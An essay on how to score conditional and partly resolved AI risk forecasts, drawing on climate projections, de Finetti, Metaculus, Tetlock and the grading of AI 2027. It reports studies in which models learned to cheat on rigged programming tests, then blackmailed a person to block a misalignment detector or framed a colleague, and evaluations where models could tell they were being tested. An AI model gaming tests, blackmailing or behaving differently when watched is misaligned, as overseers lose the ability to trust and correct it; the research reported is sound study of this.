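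The number of consistent projections rose from ten to 14 because five became consistent after the adjustment and one, made by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, became inconsistent. Mitchell's projection had the temperature about right because it combined too strong a response with too little forcing. A fair adjustment has to be able to lower a projection's rating as well as raise it. The average skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment.

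A 1988 study led by James Hansen, which featured in testimony to the US Congress, shows what the adjustment can and can't do. Hansen's team published three scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumed growth in forcing | Skill before adjustment | Skill after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high emissions | 97% faster than observed | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B, "most plausible" | 27% faster than observed | 0.48 | 0.79 |
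| C, drastic cuts | Roughly zero after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27, the ratio of projected to actual forcing, leaves an excess of roughly 21% per unit of forcing, which is within the range of uncertainty. The 54% error that critics cited as a failure of the model therefore came mostly from a failure to predict emissions. Scenario C did worse after the adjustment because its conditions were too different from the real ones. The method assumes that temperature responds steadily and proportionally to forcing, which does not hold when forcing stops growing. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* shows a selection of the projections against both time and forcing.

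AI risk predictions are much harder to adjust than climate predictions. Safety effort has no unit like watts per square metre, and no known formula connects it to the chance of a failure. Cotra's essay gives odds for a world with little special effort but none for a world with more, as if Hansen had published Scenario A without B or C.

Authors could fix this by giving probabilities for several levels of effort. Suppose an author wrote in 2022 that a certain kind of deception had a 60% chance of appearing with baseline measures alone and a 20% chance if companies also monitored models' internals. If companies did monitor internals and the deception didn't appear, the resolver would score the 20% forecast, giving a Brier score of 0.04 instead of the 0.36 that the 60% forecast would get. As with any scored probability, the resolver must take the 20% from the original text.

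### Comparing developers and models

When some developers took a measure and others didn't, the resolver can compare their results. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did worst.

It would be rash to credit those differences to any one safety measure, because models from different companies also differ in size, training data and purpose. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users, half of whom would reward harmful or flattering answers. Larger models exploited those users less when playing a therapist (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84), but more when acting as a general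 assistant giving advice (+0.81). Someone comparing a cautious company's large model with a careless company's small one could therefore conclude that caution reduced harm or increased it, depending on the test. Most existing safety benchmarks also failed to predict which models would become harmful.

Detection is another confounder. A company with good monitors will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't look, so the more careful company can appear to have the worse record. Companies may also adopt a measure because their models have already caused trouble, just as people who take medicine are often sicker than people who don't. And if one company publishes a successful technique, its rivals can copy it, which shrinks the difference between them even if the technique works well.

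Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no clear attempts by the tested models to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some cases, but human reviewers judged every case they sampled a false alarm. The institute had made its tests look more like real use, and models then remarked less often that they were being tested. But they could still often tell the sabotage scenarios from real work because the stakes were unusually high. The good result could therefore come from effective training, models that would have been harmless without it, or models that recognised the test.

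The most useful comparisons hold as much constant as possible. A resolver could run the same tests on versions of a company's model from before and after the company adopted a countermeasure, or compare models with similar capabilities from different companies. Even these comparisons give more evidence about everyday failures than about takeover, which no company has experienced with or without countermeasures.

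### Removing the measure in an experiment

Researchers avoid most of these confounders by training the same model with and without a measure. One example is research on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether models that learn to cheat on programming tasks also start to misbehave elsewhere. Outsiders can't inspect the Anthropic training environments and models it used, so two other groups rebuilt the experiment with open models.

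Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose automatic tests they had made incorrect. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers. They compared three versions of the training, with five runs of each:

- In the version with no countermeasure, the model could cheat freely.
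- In the second version, the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable during this training. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and they hope it stops the model from learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.
- In the third version, the researchers fixed the loopholes so that cheating didn't work.

They then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role. The misalignment score was the average of ten measures, and a higher score meant worse misalignment.

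Without a countermeasure, models that learned to cheat had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 depending on the run, clearly worse than models that never learned. With inoculation prompting, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned. For a prediction that this kind of training spreads misbehaviour unless developers intervene, these results are much better evidence than a history in which every developer intervened, because they show what happened both with and without the countermeasure.

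Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message earlier, through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no countermeasure. A company that used this measure and tested it by questioning the model would have believed it was protected. The resolver should therefore record separately whether a company adopted a measure and whether the measure worked.

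The other group's results were less clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most conditions, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One run of a small model, Olmo 7B, framed the colleague in 65% of trials, while the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed in the basic version of the experiment. The Olmo control, which had the same training but no chance to cheat, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so without it the researchers would have attributed too much of the increase to cheating.

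Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting either. On two tests, the models trained with it behaved worst. The researchers ran each version of the prompt only once, on one small model, so I give Jose and Stastny's five runs more weight.

 But Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one training environment, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

Experiments on current models also can't show what a model able to overpower humanity would do, and nobody could safely remove the countermeasures from such a model to find out. *Appendices* compares such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn about the danger from an approaching human spaceship, which would teach them little. Cotra thought experiments on the models of 2022 had a similar problem, because those models couldn't understand their situation well enough to deceive anyone strategically. Models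 have improved greatly since then, so experiments can now test her claims about deception more directly.

### Prevention as an excuse and absence as a refutation

People who warn of AI risk can abuse the countermeasure condition by crediting prevention for every harm that fails to appear, since some company will always have done something about safety. An author who claims prevention should be able to name a measure that developers took before the predicted date of the harm, and cite a comparison or an experiment in which the measure made a difference. There is some evidence of this kind for inoculation prompting, but not for a general increase in concern about safety.

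Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat every absent harm as a refutation. If developers took the measure that the author called for, the harm could be absent because the measure worked or because the prediction was wrong. The critic needs evidence that developers skipped the measure or that it has no effect. If neither side has evidence for its explanation, the resolver should record the cause as unknown.

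The dispute over the year 2000 computer bug shows how long that uncertainty can last. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, including about 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia, and 1 January 2000 passed with little disruption. The economist John Quiggin, who had argued beforehand that most of the work was unnecessary, recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory.

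During 1999 the sceptics predicted that even unprepared countries, schools and businesses would be fine, and they were largely right. This was their best evidence, because many experts had expected dire results in countries that had done little, and governments had warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia. Supporters of the repairs replied that repaired systems had protected unrepaired ones through a kind of herd immunity. Newsday adds that many countries relied less on computers than the United States did and benefited from American solutions. It also reports hundreds of incidents, including problems at more than a dozen nuclear power plants.

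Both sides were probably right about different claims. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's post had found Y2K faults that would have affected medical laboratories serving millions of patients, so some repairs clearly prevented trouble. But the experience of unprepared countries counts against the prediction of widespread collapse, even allowing for their lighter use of computers. Governments could have learned more by choosing some unimportant systems in advance, leaving them unrepaired and recording what went wrong. There was almost no serious research on how bad the problem had been or which responses were worth their cost, and 25 years later hardly anyone had changed their mind.

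## Scoring a claim whose condition failed or was only partly met

If a company takes the precaution urged in a warning, the warning's condition has failed, and the resolver has to decide how to score the warning. That decision depends on what a person commits to by saying "if A then B".

Suppose an author predicts that if a certain company stops monitoring its AI agents in 2027 (A), one of those agents will cause a security breach costing over $10 million that year (B). The author estimates that P(A) = 0.2 and P(B given A) = 0.7.

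### Three readings of "if A then B"

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti read "if A, then B" as a bet that is void if A doesn't happen. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, translates a 1928 manuscript in which de Finetti imagines someone betting that a coin will show heads if he throws it. If he never throws the coin, he can't claim to have won. In 1932 lectures, de Finetti compared this to a bet on a football match that is void if the teams draw.

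Formal logic traditionally reads a conditional differently, as a material conditional, which is false only when A happens and B does not. On this reading, the man who never threw his coin said something true. De Finetti saw that the material conditional is true whenever the called-off bet has not been lost. In the example, the chance of losing the bet is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the material conditional has a probability of 0.94.

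Someone who says "if A then B" may also expect A to happen. In that case the sentence is a joint forecast, and the speaker has to be scored on P(A) as well.

| What happens | Probability | Called-off bet | Material conditional | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops, breach | 0.14 | Won | True | Scored on A and on B |
| Monitoring stops, no breach | 0.06 | Lost | False | Scored on A and on B |
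| Monitoring continues | 0.80 | Void | True | Scored on A only |

The material conditional is a poor basis for scoring because it makes the claim true by default 80% of the time. The opposite claim, that there will be no breach if monitoring stops, is also true in those cases. The material conditional can also favor one forecaster when neither forecast has been tested. A critic who gives a breach only a 10% chance if monitoring stops would give the material conditional a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the company keeps monitoring, the author gets a better Brier score than the critic, 0.004 compared with 0.032, although they disagreed only about what would happen if monitoring stopped.

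The called-off bet should therefore be the default for AI risk predictions. It fits Cotra's essay, for example, because she adopted two of her three assumptions without asserting that they were true. The joint reading is fair only if the author also made a forecast of A.

### Splitting a joint forecast

The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A), here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. De Finetti derived this rule from betting. Suppose the author accepts bets at the odds above but values a ticket that pays $1 if both events happen at 20 cents instead of 14. An opponent can then make three trades:

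- sell the author that ticket for 20 cents
- sell the author a ticket that pays 70 cents if monitoring continues, for 56 cents
- buy from the author, for 70 cents, a called-off bet that pays $1 if both events happen and refunds the 70 cents if monitoring continues.

The opponent takes in 76 cents and spends 70. All later payments cancel out whatever the company does, so the opponent keeps six cents. Only a price of 14 cents protects the author from a certain loss.

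Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log score of a joint forecast splits into two parts:

−ln P(A and B) = −ln P(A) − ln P(B given A)

| What happens | Part for A | Part for B given A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops, breach | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.97 |
| Monitoring stops, no breach | 1.61 | 1.20 | 2.81 |
| Monitoring continues | 0.22 | – | 0.22 |

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* points out that the log score is the same whether someone forecasts the two events in turn or together. The resolver should still publish the parts separately. In the first row, the author was right about the danger, and most of the penalty comes from having thought it unlikely that the company would stop monitoring.

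The Brier score doesn't split this way, but a resolver can still score the probability of A and the probability of B given A separately, then add the results. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) shows that a sum of proper scores for such parts is itself proper, so forecasters have no reason to misstate either probability.

The log score has another advantage in automated betting markets where each trader changes the current probabilities and receives a payment based on a scoring rule. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that, with the log rule, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday leaves the market's probability of rain on Monday unchanged. When there are at least three possible outcomes, no other rule guarantees this. Under another rule, a trader with a view about breaches could shift the market's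 estimate of whether the company will stop monitoring, without having risked anything on that question.

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus treats conditional questions as called-off bets, but it asks them in pairs. Each pair links a "parent" question, the condition, to a "child" question, the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. Metaculus (2023) launched the format with the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters gave this a 56% chance if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short, Metaculus would annul the 56% forecast and score only the 44% one.

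Asking for both probabilities provides a forecast to score whether or not the condition holds. Suppose the author also gives a breach a 10% chance if monitoring continues. The author's overall chance of a breach is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%. A critic who thinks monitoring makes no difference could agree with that overall figure and give 22% in both cases. If monitoring continues and there is no breach, the author gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the critic gets 0.05. This time the author has earned the better score by forecasting what would happen if monitoring continued.

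Metaculus also distinguishes between two kinds of unscored question. According to its FAQ, a question is ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them, one of its assumptions failed, or its condition didn't occur. The resolver should therefore annul the author's claim if the company demonstrably kept monitoring its agents, but label it ambiguous if the company's records are secret and its former employees disagree. Before April 2023 Metaculus labelled both kinds "ambiguous", so its older records don't show how often a condition or assumption failed.

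The platform gives fairness as one reason for not scoring these questions. If two careful forecasters reasonably read the same question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. It also warns about questions that have a clear way to resolve Yes but no clear way to resolve No, which in practice can only resolve Yes or be annulled. Some AI warnings have this defect. If an author will accept that a system is superintelligent only after it has caused a catastrophe, every system that behaves well leads to an annulment, and the warning can never be scored as wrong.

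### What annulment costs

Annulling a claim whose condition failed is fair to the author, but it leaves much less evidence. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. If every claim on a list had a condition with a 20% chance of holding, the resolver would expect to annul 80% of them.

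Small differences in skill take many forecasts to detect. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's average Brier score is lower by only 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 340 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. If only a fifth of the conditions held and the other forecasts went unscored, the two forecasters would need to make about 1,700 conditional forecasts each.

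Annulment also lets forecasters avoid being scored by attaching unlikely conditions to their predictions. Someone who publishes ten alarming predictions, each with an independent condition that has a 2% chance of holding, has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being scored on none of them. A critic can do the same by predicting that AI will remain safe if every company follows an unusually strict standard.

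The simplest remedy is to report the annulled share beside the score. Readers learn much more about the record from "Average Brier score 0.12 on 6 claims, with 31 annulled and 3 ambiguous" than from 0.12 alone. The resolver should also score any separate forecast of the condition. If monitoring continues, an author who gave A a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who gave a 95% chance that the company would stop gets 0.90. The resolver still annuls the prediction about breaches in both cases. If the author never gave a probability for A, the resolver has no forecast of the condition to score and shouldn't infer one from the author's choice to write about it.

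Language models need supervision when they judge whether a condition was met. Bosse and colleagues had three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolve 1,499 questions, with Opus 4.5 consulted when they disagreed. Without Opus, the Gemini agents would have annulled none. An expert who checked a random 100 questions found three that should have been annulled, and the full system had annulled only one of them. Newer models may annul more readily, but the agents also had trouble establishing that something did not happen when nobody would have reported it. In AI risk predictions, a condition that a company failed to take some precaution is often of this kind, which is another reason for a person to check it.

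### Half-met conditions

If the company stops monitoring half of its agents, a strict resolver would annul the claim because the condition never fully held. De Finetti's logic similarly makes a conditional void if its condition is indeterminate. But *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (2019) notes that his original reasons for the theory don't support this choice, and that logicians have long disputed it. An indeterminate condition isn't quite the same as a half-met one, but both leave it unclear whether the bet still applies.

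The alternative is to keep the claim and give it less weight:

Weighted score = *w* × ordinary score

The weight *w* ranges from 0, if the condition failed completely, to 1, if it fully held. With *w* = 0.5 and no breach, the author's 70% forecast gets a weighted Brier score of 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245. When averaging several claims, the resolver divides by the sum of the weights, so this one counts as half a claim. The weight reflects only how fully the condition was met, so an outcome that partly occurred needs separate treatment.

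Weighting changes which forecast gets the best expected score. Suppose the author thinks there is a 20% chance that the company stops all monitoring, which would bring a 70% chance of a breach, and another 20% chance that it stops half, which would bring a 40% chance. The author has to state one probability, *p*, to cover both cases. Leaving out terms that don't depend on *p*, the expected weighted Brier score is

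0.2 × 1 × (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.2 × 0.5 × (*p* − 0.4)²

This is lowest at

*p* = (0.2 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60

The log score gives the same answer. In general, forecasters get the best expected weighted score by stating the average probability of the outcome across all the ways the condition might turn out, with each counted by its likelihood times its weight. A forecaster who knew the weights in advance should therefore say 60%, but someone who wrote 70% in an old essay was describing a complete stop. Letting half-met cases decide that writer's record would be unfair, so the resolver should publish the average score both with and without them.

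### Weights set after the outcome

The weighted score works only if the resolver chooses the weight without knowing the outcome. Otherwise, a breach makes the missing half of the monitoring look crucial, and a quiet year makes it look trivial. Let *q* be the true chance of a breach, *w*₁ the weight that the resolver chooses after a breach, and *w*₀ the weight after no breach. The forecast with the best expected score is no longer *q* but

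*p* = *q* *w*₁ / (*q* *w*₁ + (1 − *q*) *w*₀)

If the company has stopped half its monitoring, so that *q* is 40%, the weights have this effect:

| How the resolver sets the weight | After a breach | After no breach | Forecast that scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Afterwards, favouring alarm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Afterwards, favouring reassurance | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14% |

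The formula is a simple case of a result discussed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015): multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper. In the extreme case, people check forecasts only after a disaster, and "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", as Lerch and colleagues put it. In the formula, *w*₀ is then zero and the best forecast is always 100%.

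A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how badly selecting claims by what happened can mislead. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, while an "extremist" predicted values that were far too high every time. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster had an average log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. But when Lerch and colleagues counted only the highest 5% of actual values, the extremist scored 1.88 and the good forecaster 2.30. A resolver can safely select claims by what the forecaster said instead, for example by checking every forecast above 60%.

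Metaculus applies the same principle to time. It averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, with weights fixed in advance. A question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as Yes. When it does, the remaining days still count, with a score of zero. If Metaculus left them out, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later.

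Setting the weight before anyone announces the outcome is not always enough, because hints about the outcome can cause the same problem. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose you think a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, but the bet goes ahead only if a laser scan finds that the chance is at least 50%. If the true chance is either 20% or 60%, every bet that goes ahead has a 60% chance of heads, so 60% is the right price. Similarly, if the person judging whether monitoring was adequate has heard rumours of a breach, forecasters do better by overstating the danger. This is another reason to keep evidence about the outcome away from the people who judge the condition.

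### Why a good score doesn't show causation

Even if the resolver does everything right, a good score on a forecast of B given A doesn't show that A causes B. Suppose the company's managers may be either careless or careful. Careless managers stop monitoring the agents and also neglect other security, so they face a 70% chance of a breach whether or not anyone monitors the agents. Careful managers keep monitoring and face a 10% chance. The author's forecasts of 70% if monitoring stops and 10% if it continues are then exactly right, but a law that forced careless managers to keep monitoring would leave their risk at 70%.

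Dynomight makes the same point with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest vitamin D itself reduces the risk only a little, if at all. Causation can also run backwards, since a company might stop monitoring to save money after an expensive breach. Requiring A to come before B rules this out, but it doesn't remove the effect of careless managers.

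Dynomight's blog post is about futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by comparing conditional betting markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had raised the same objection to futarchy in 2015. Hanson disagreed in the comments on Dynomight's post, arguing that traders will settle on whichever conditional probability wins bets and that decision-makers should use the same one. When Dynomight pressed him on whether that probability would be the causal one, Hanson declined to say which kind of probability decisions need. His reply therefore doesn't help a resolver who wants to know whether a precaution worked.

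Metaculus says that two questions may make a good conditional pair because one event causes the other or because a third factor drives both. Many AI warnings are causal claims, because they are meant to persuade companies to adopt a precaution. A good score supports the forecast of what happens at companies without the precaution, but showing that the precaution would help requires a controlled experiment, such as training the same model with and without it.

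## Giving partial credit when the outcome is mixed

Sometimes a prediction's condition clearly holds, but the predicted failure only partly happens, or the evidence about it conflicts. Many resolvers would grade such a prediction 0.5. That grade can mean either that the outcome half happened or that the resolver is 50% sure it happened, and these need different scoring formulas.

### Half happened or half sure

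Suppose an author gave a 60% chance that a company's AI agents would cause a serious security breach. In one case, the agents leak some records and do about half the damage the author described. Everyone agrees on the facts, and the outcome half happened. In another, a serious breach occurs, but investigators can't tell whether an agent or an employee caused it. The author was either right or wrong, and the resolver doesn't know which.

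Write *p* for the author's probability and *w* for the grade. (In the formula for half-met conditions, *w* described the condition instead.) The two versions of the Brier score are:

Extent score = (*p* − *w*)²

Doubt score = *w*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *w*)*p*²

The extent score uses the grade as the outcome. The doubt score averages the ordinary scores for Yes and No, weighting each by the chance that that answer is correct. With a forecast of *p* = 0.6 and a grade of *w* = 0.5, the extent score is (0.1)² = 0.01, which is almost perfect. The doubt score is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

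Multiplying out the doubt score gives *p*² − 2*pw* + *w*, which equals (*p* − *w*)² + *w*(1 − *w*). The two scores therefore differ by *w*(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 for a grade of 0.5 and zero for a grade of 0 or 1. This difference doesn't depend on *p*, so the gap between two people's scores on the same claim is the same under either formula.

The choice matters when a resolver averages over many claims. Under the extent score, an author who says 50% about everything gets a perfect 0 on every claim graded 0.5. If four claims out of ten have that grade, the author's average is 0.15 instead of the 0.25 that guessing 50% every time should earn. A resolver who uses the extent score for doubtful cases therefore gives the author a better score just because the resolver doesn't know what happened.

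Even when the outcome really did half happen, the extent score suits only some forecasts. It works for "60% of large companies will stop monitoring their agents", because that number predicts an extent, but not for "a 60% chance of a breach", where the number is a probability. Under the extent score, forecasters do best by stating the extent they expect on average. For example, someone who gives a full breach a 50% chance, half a breach 20% and no breach 30% should say 60%. An old essay's author had no such scale in mind, so for a yes-or-no claim the resolver should ask whether the partial outcome satisfies the wording and, if that is unclear, score the claim both as true and as false.

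When the doubt is about the facts, the resolver can estimate *w* from how often independent raters agree. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 forecasts from 14 documents on international politics. Raters who had not seen the documents then researched whether each event had occurred, and could answer "not sure" or "I don't know". When two raters both gave a definite verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If the raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, their accuracy *a* satisfies

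*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.79

so *a* is about 0.88. If events are as likely to happen as not, one rater's "true" makes *w* = 0.88, and two matching verdicts raise it to 0.98. At *w* = 0.88, the 60% forecast has a doubt score of 0.18 instead of the 0.16 for a certain Yes. The correction was also small in the study. Of the events that the documents seemed to give a 90% chance, raters marked 80.4% as true, and allowing for their errors raised this to 84.2%. If the raters share a bias, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

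### Tetlock's adjustments

Experts whose forecasts fail often ask for partial credit because they were "almost right". Tetlock tested whether such credit would change the results of *Expert Political Judgment*. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's 2007 *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, not the Armstrong who organised the Kurzweil panels.) Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better, and the hedgehogs objected to the scoring.

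His fuzzy-set adjustment accounts for the "almost right" defence. In fuzzy-set theory, something can belong partly to a category, so a near miss might count as 0.3 instead of 0. An expert who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen would then score (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 instead of 0.81.

The difficulty adjustment accounts for some questions being harder than others. If a type of event happens 10% of the time, someone who always predicts 10% gets an average Brier score of 0.09, so an expert who averages 0.10 has done slightly worse than that simple rule. If the events happen half the time, always predicting 50% gives an average of 0.25, so an expert who averages 0.20 has done better than the rule.

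According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review for CXO Advisory, allowing for difficulty helped both foxes and hedgehogs, so the hedgehogs didn't catch up. Credit for near misses narrowed the gap because the hedgehogs missed more often, but only implausibly large credit closed it. Tetlock also allowed for disputes about what had happened, but this didn't change the comparison because foxes and hedgehogs disputed the facts about equally often.

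The obvious objection to all such adjustments is that a large enough one can make any failed forecast score well. A 90% forecast that failed scores the same as a coin flip if it gets a credit of 0.4, and perfectly if it gets 0.9. The resolver can address this by asking how much credit would change the conclusion, and whether that much is believable.

Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. The bold forecaster says 90% each time and gets an average Brier score of 0.41, while the cautious one says 60% each time and gets 0.26. Suppose also that all ten outcomes were close, whether or not the event happened.

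| Who gets the adjustment | Credit per near miss at which the bold forecaster catches up |
|---|---|
| Only the bold forecaster | 0.19 |
| Both forecasters | 0.50 |
| Both, and narrow successes lose the same amount | Never |

In the last row, the gap stays at 0.15 however large the adjustment is. In practice, experts argued for something closer to the first row. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they often called their own failures near misses, but almost none excused a rival's failures that way.

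A better defence of hedgehogs is that bold forecasters are often the only ones to predict a great surprise. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock accept that this has some merit, but point out that bold forecasters also have a high rate of false alarms, and that whether the successes are worth the false alarms is a value judgement. As with the "right mistake" defence, the resolver should keep that judgement out of the accuracy score.

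### Claims with several parts

A compound claim predicts several things at once, and usually some of them happen. In 2007 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that outside actors were not likely to be a major driver of violence in Iraq or of its prospects for stability. Lehner and colleagues split this into a claim about violence and a claim about stability. Readers took the sentence to give each claim a probability of about 82.5%. The raters' verdicts were that the claim about violence was false and the claim about stability was true, although in each case only one of the two raters felt able to decide. The Brier score depends heavily on what the resolver does with this result:

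| Treatment | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One claim, which failed because part of it failed | 0.68 |
| Two claims, one right and one wrong | 0.36 |
| One claim that half happened | 0.11 |

The middle figure is also the doubt score for *w* = 0.5. If every part has the same probability, scoring the parts separately gives the doubt score, with *w* equal to the share of parts that came true. Splitting a claim therefore gives a much less generous score than calling it half true, and readers can see which half failed.

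Splitting a prediction into parts is harder if the author gave a probability only for the whole. If someone gives a 50% chance that A and B both happen, each must have at least a 50% chance. If A and B are independent and equally likely, each has about a 71% chance. Scoring both at 50% would make the author look less confident than they were.

The resolver can't safely work backwards from the parts of a prediction, because people's probabilities for detailed stories are often inconsistent. Gardner and Tetlock mention forecasters who think a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause, which is impossible. Tetlock once asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. When he divided the question into scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic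 downturns, the total rose to an average of 1.58, and to 2.09 among the experts he called foxes. Someone writing a long AI scenario could easily make the same mistake.

Splitting also leads to double counting when the parts are correlated. "Models will deceive evaluators", "models will hide their reasoning" and "models will fake test results" might all come true because of one flaw in training. Separate rows would then count a single insight or mistake several times, as happened with Clarke's robots. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

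*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. Seven predictions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. A practical remedy is to group the predictions that share a cause, average within each group, and then average the groups.

### The February 2026 grading of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had to make most of these choices when they graded their own work in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026. They counted only developments up to the end of 2025. For numerical predictions, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. For example, if a development took 15 months when the scenario allowed 10, its pace would be about 0.67.

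Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. They preferred the category figures, which lowered their own grade, for the sensible reason that they thought computing power was less central than what AI systems can do with it.

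The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best actual score was 74.5%. A strict resolver would mark this prediction wrong, while a generous one could say that AI reached 88% of the predicted score. But the best score was already 72% at the start, so AI made only 2.5 of the 13 points of predicted progress, or 19%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth that much in June.

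The result for coding time horizons depended on which prediction the team graded. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a steeper trajectory in a graph the team had published, which contained an error. Both trajectories predate the outcome, so a resolver can consult both. Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the better grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

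Grading the prediction about "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was also a problem. After publication, new evidence convinced the team that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning, so the predicted increase seemed not to have happened, even though they believed uplift had risen considerably during the year. One of them wrote in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

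Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these verdicts were generous. They had described coding agents that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They later found no especially heavy use of either program, but considered the prediction right in spirit. They had also imagined the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of 0 to 2 months among the top American companies.

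The hardest case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The scenario said that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. A footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but users had provoked only part of Grok's behaviour. Whether July counts is also arguable, since the prediction was about late 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo left the question open. Suppose a resolver reads the prediction as 90% confident and is 50% sure that it failed. Averaging the Brier scores for the two possible outcomes gives 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Scoring the prediction as half true would instead give 0.16, which would make it look fairly good.

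They were strict about another passage, which described a company training its model on a written specification of goals and rules. They called this an easy prediction because it was already true when they published the scenario, so a resolver should give it no credit.

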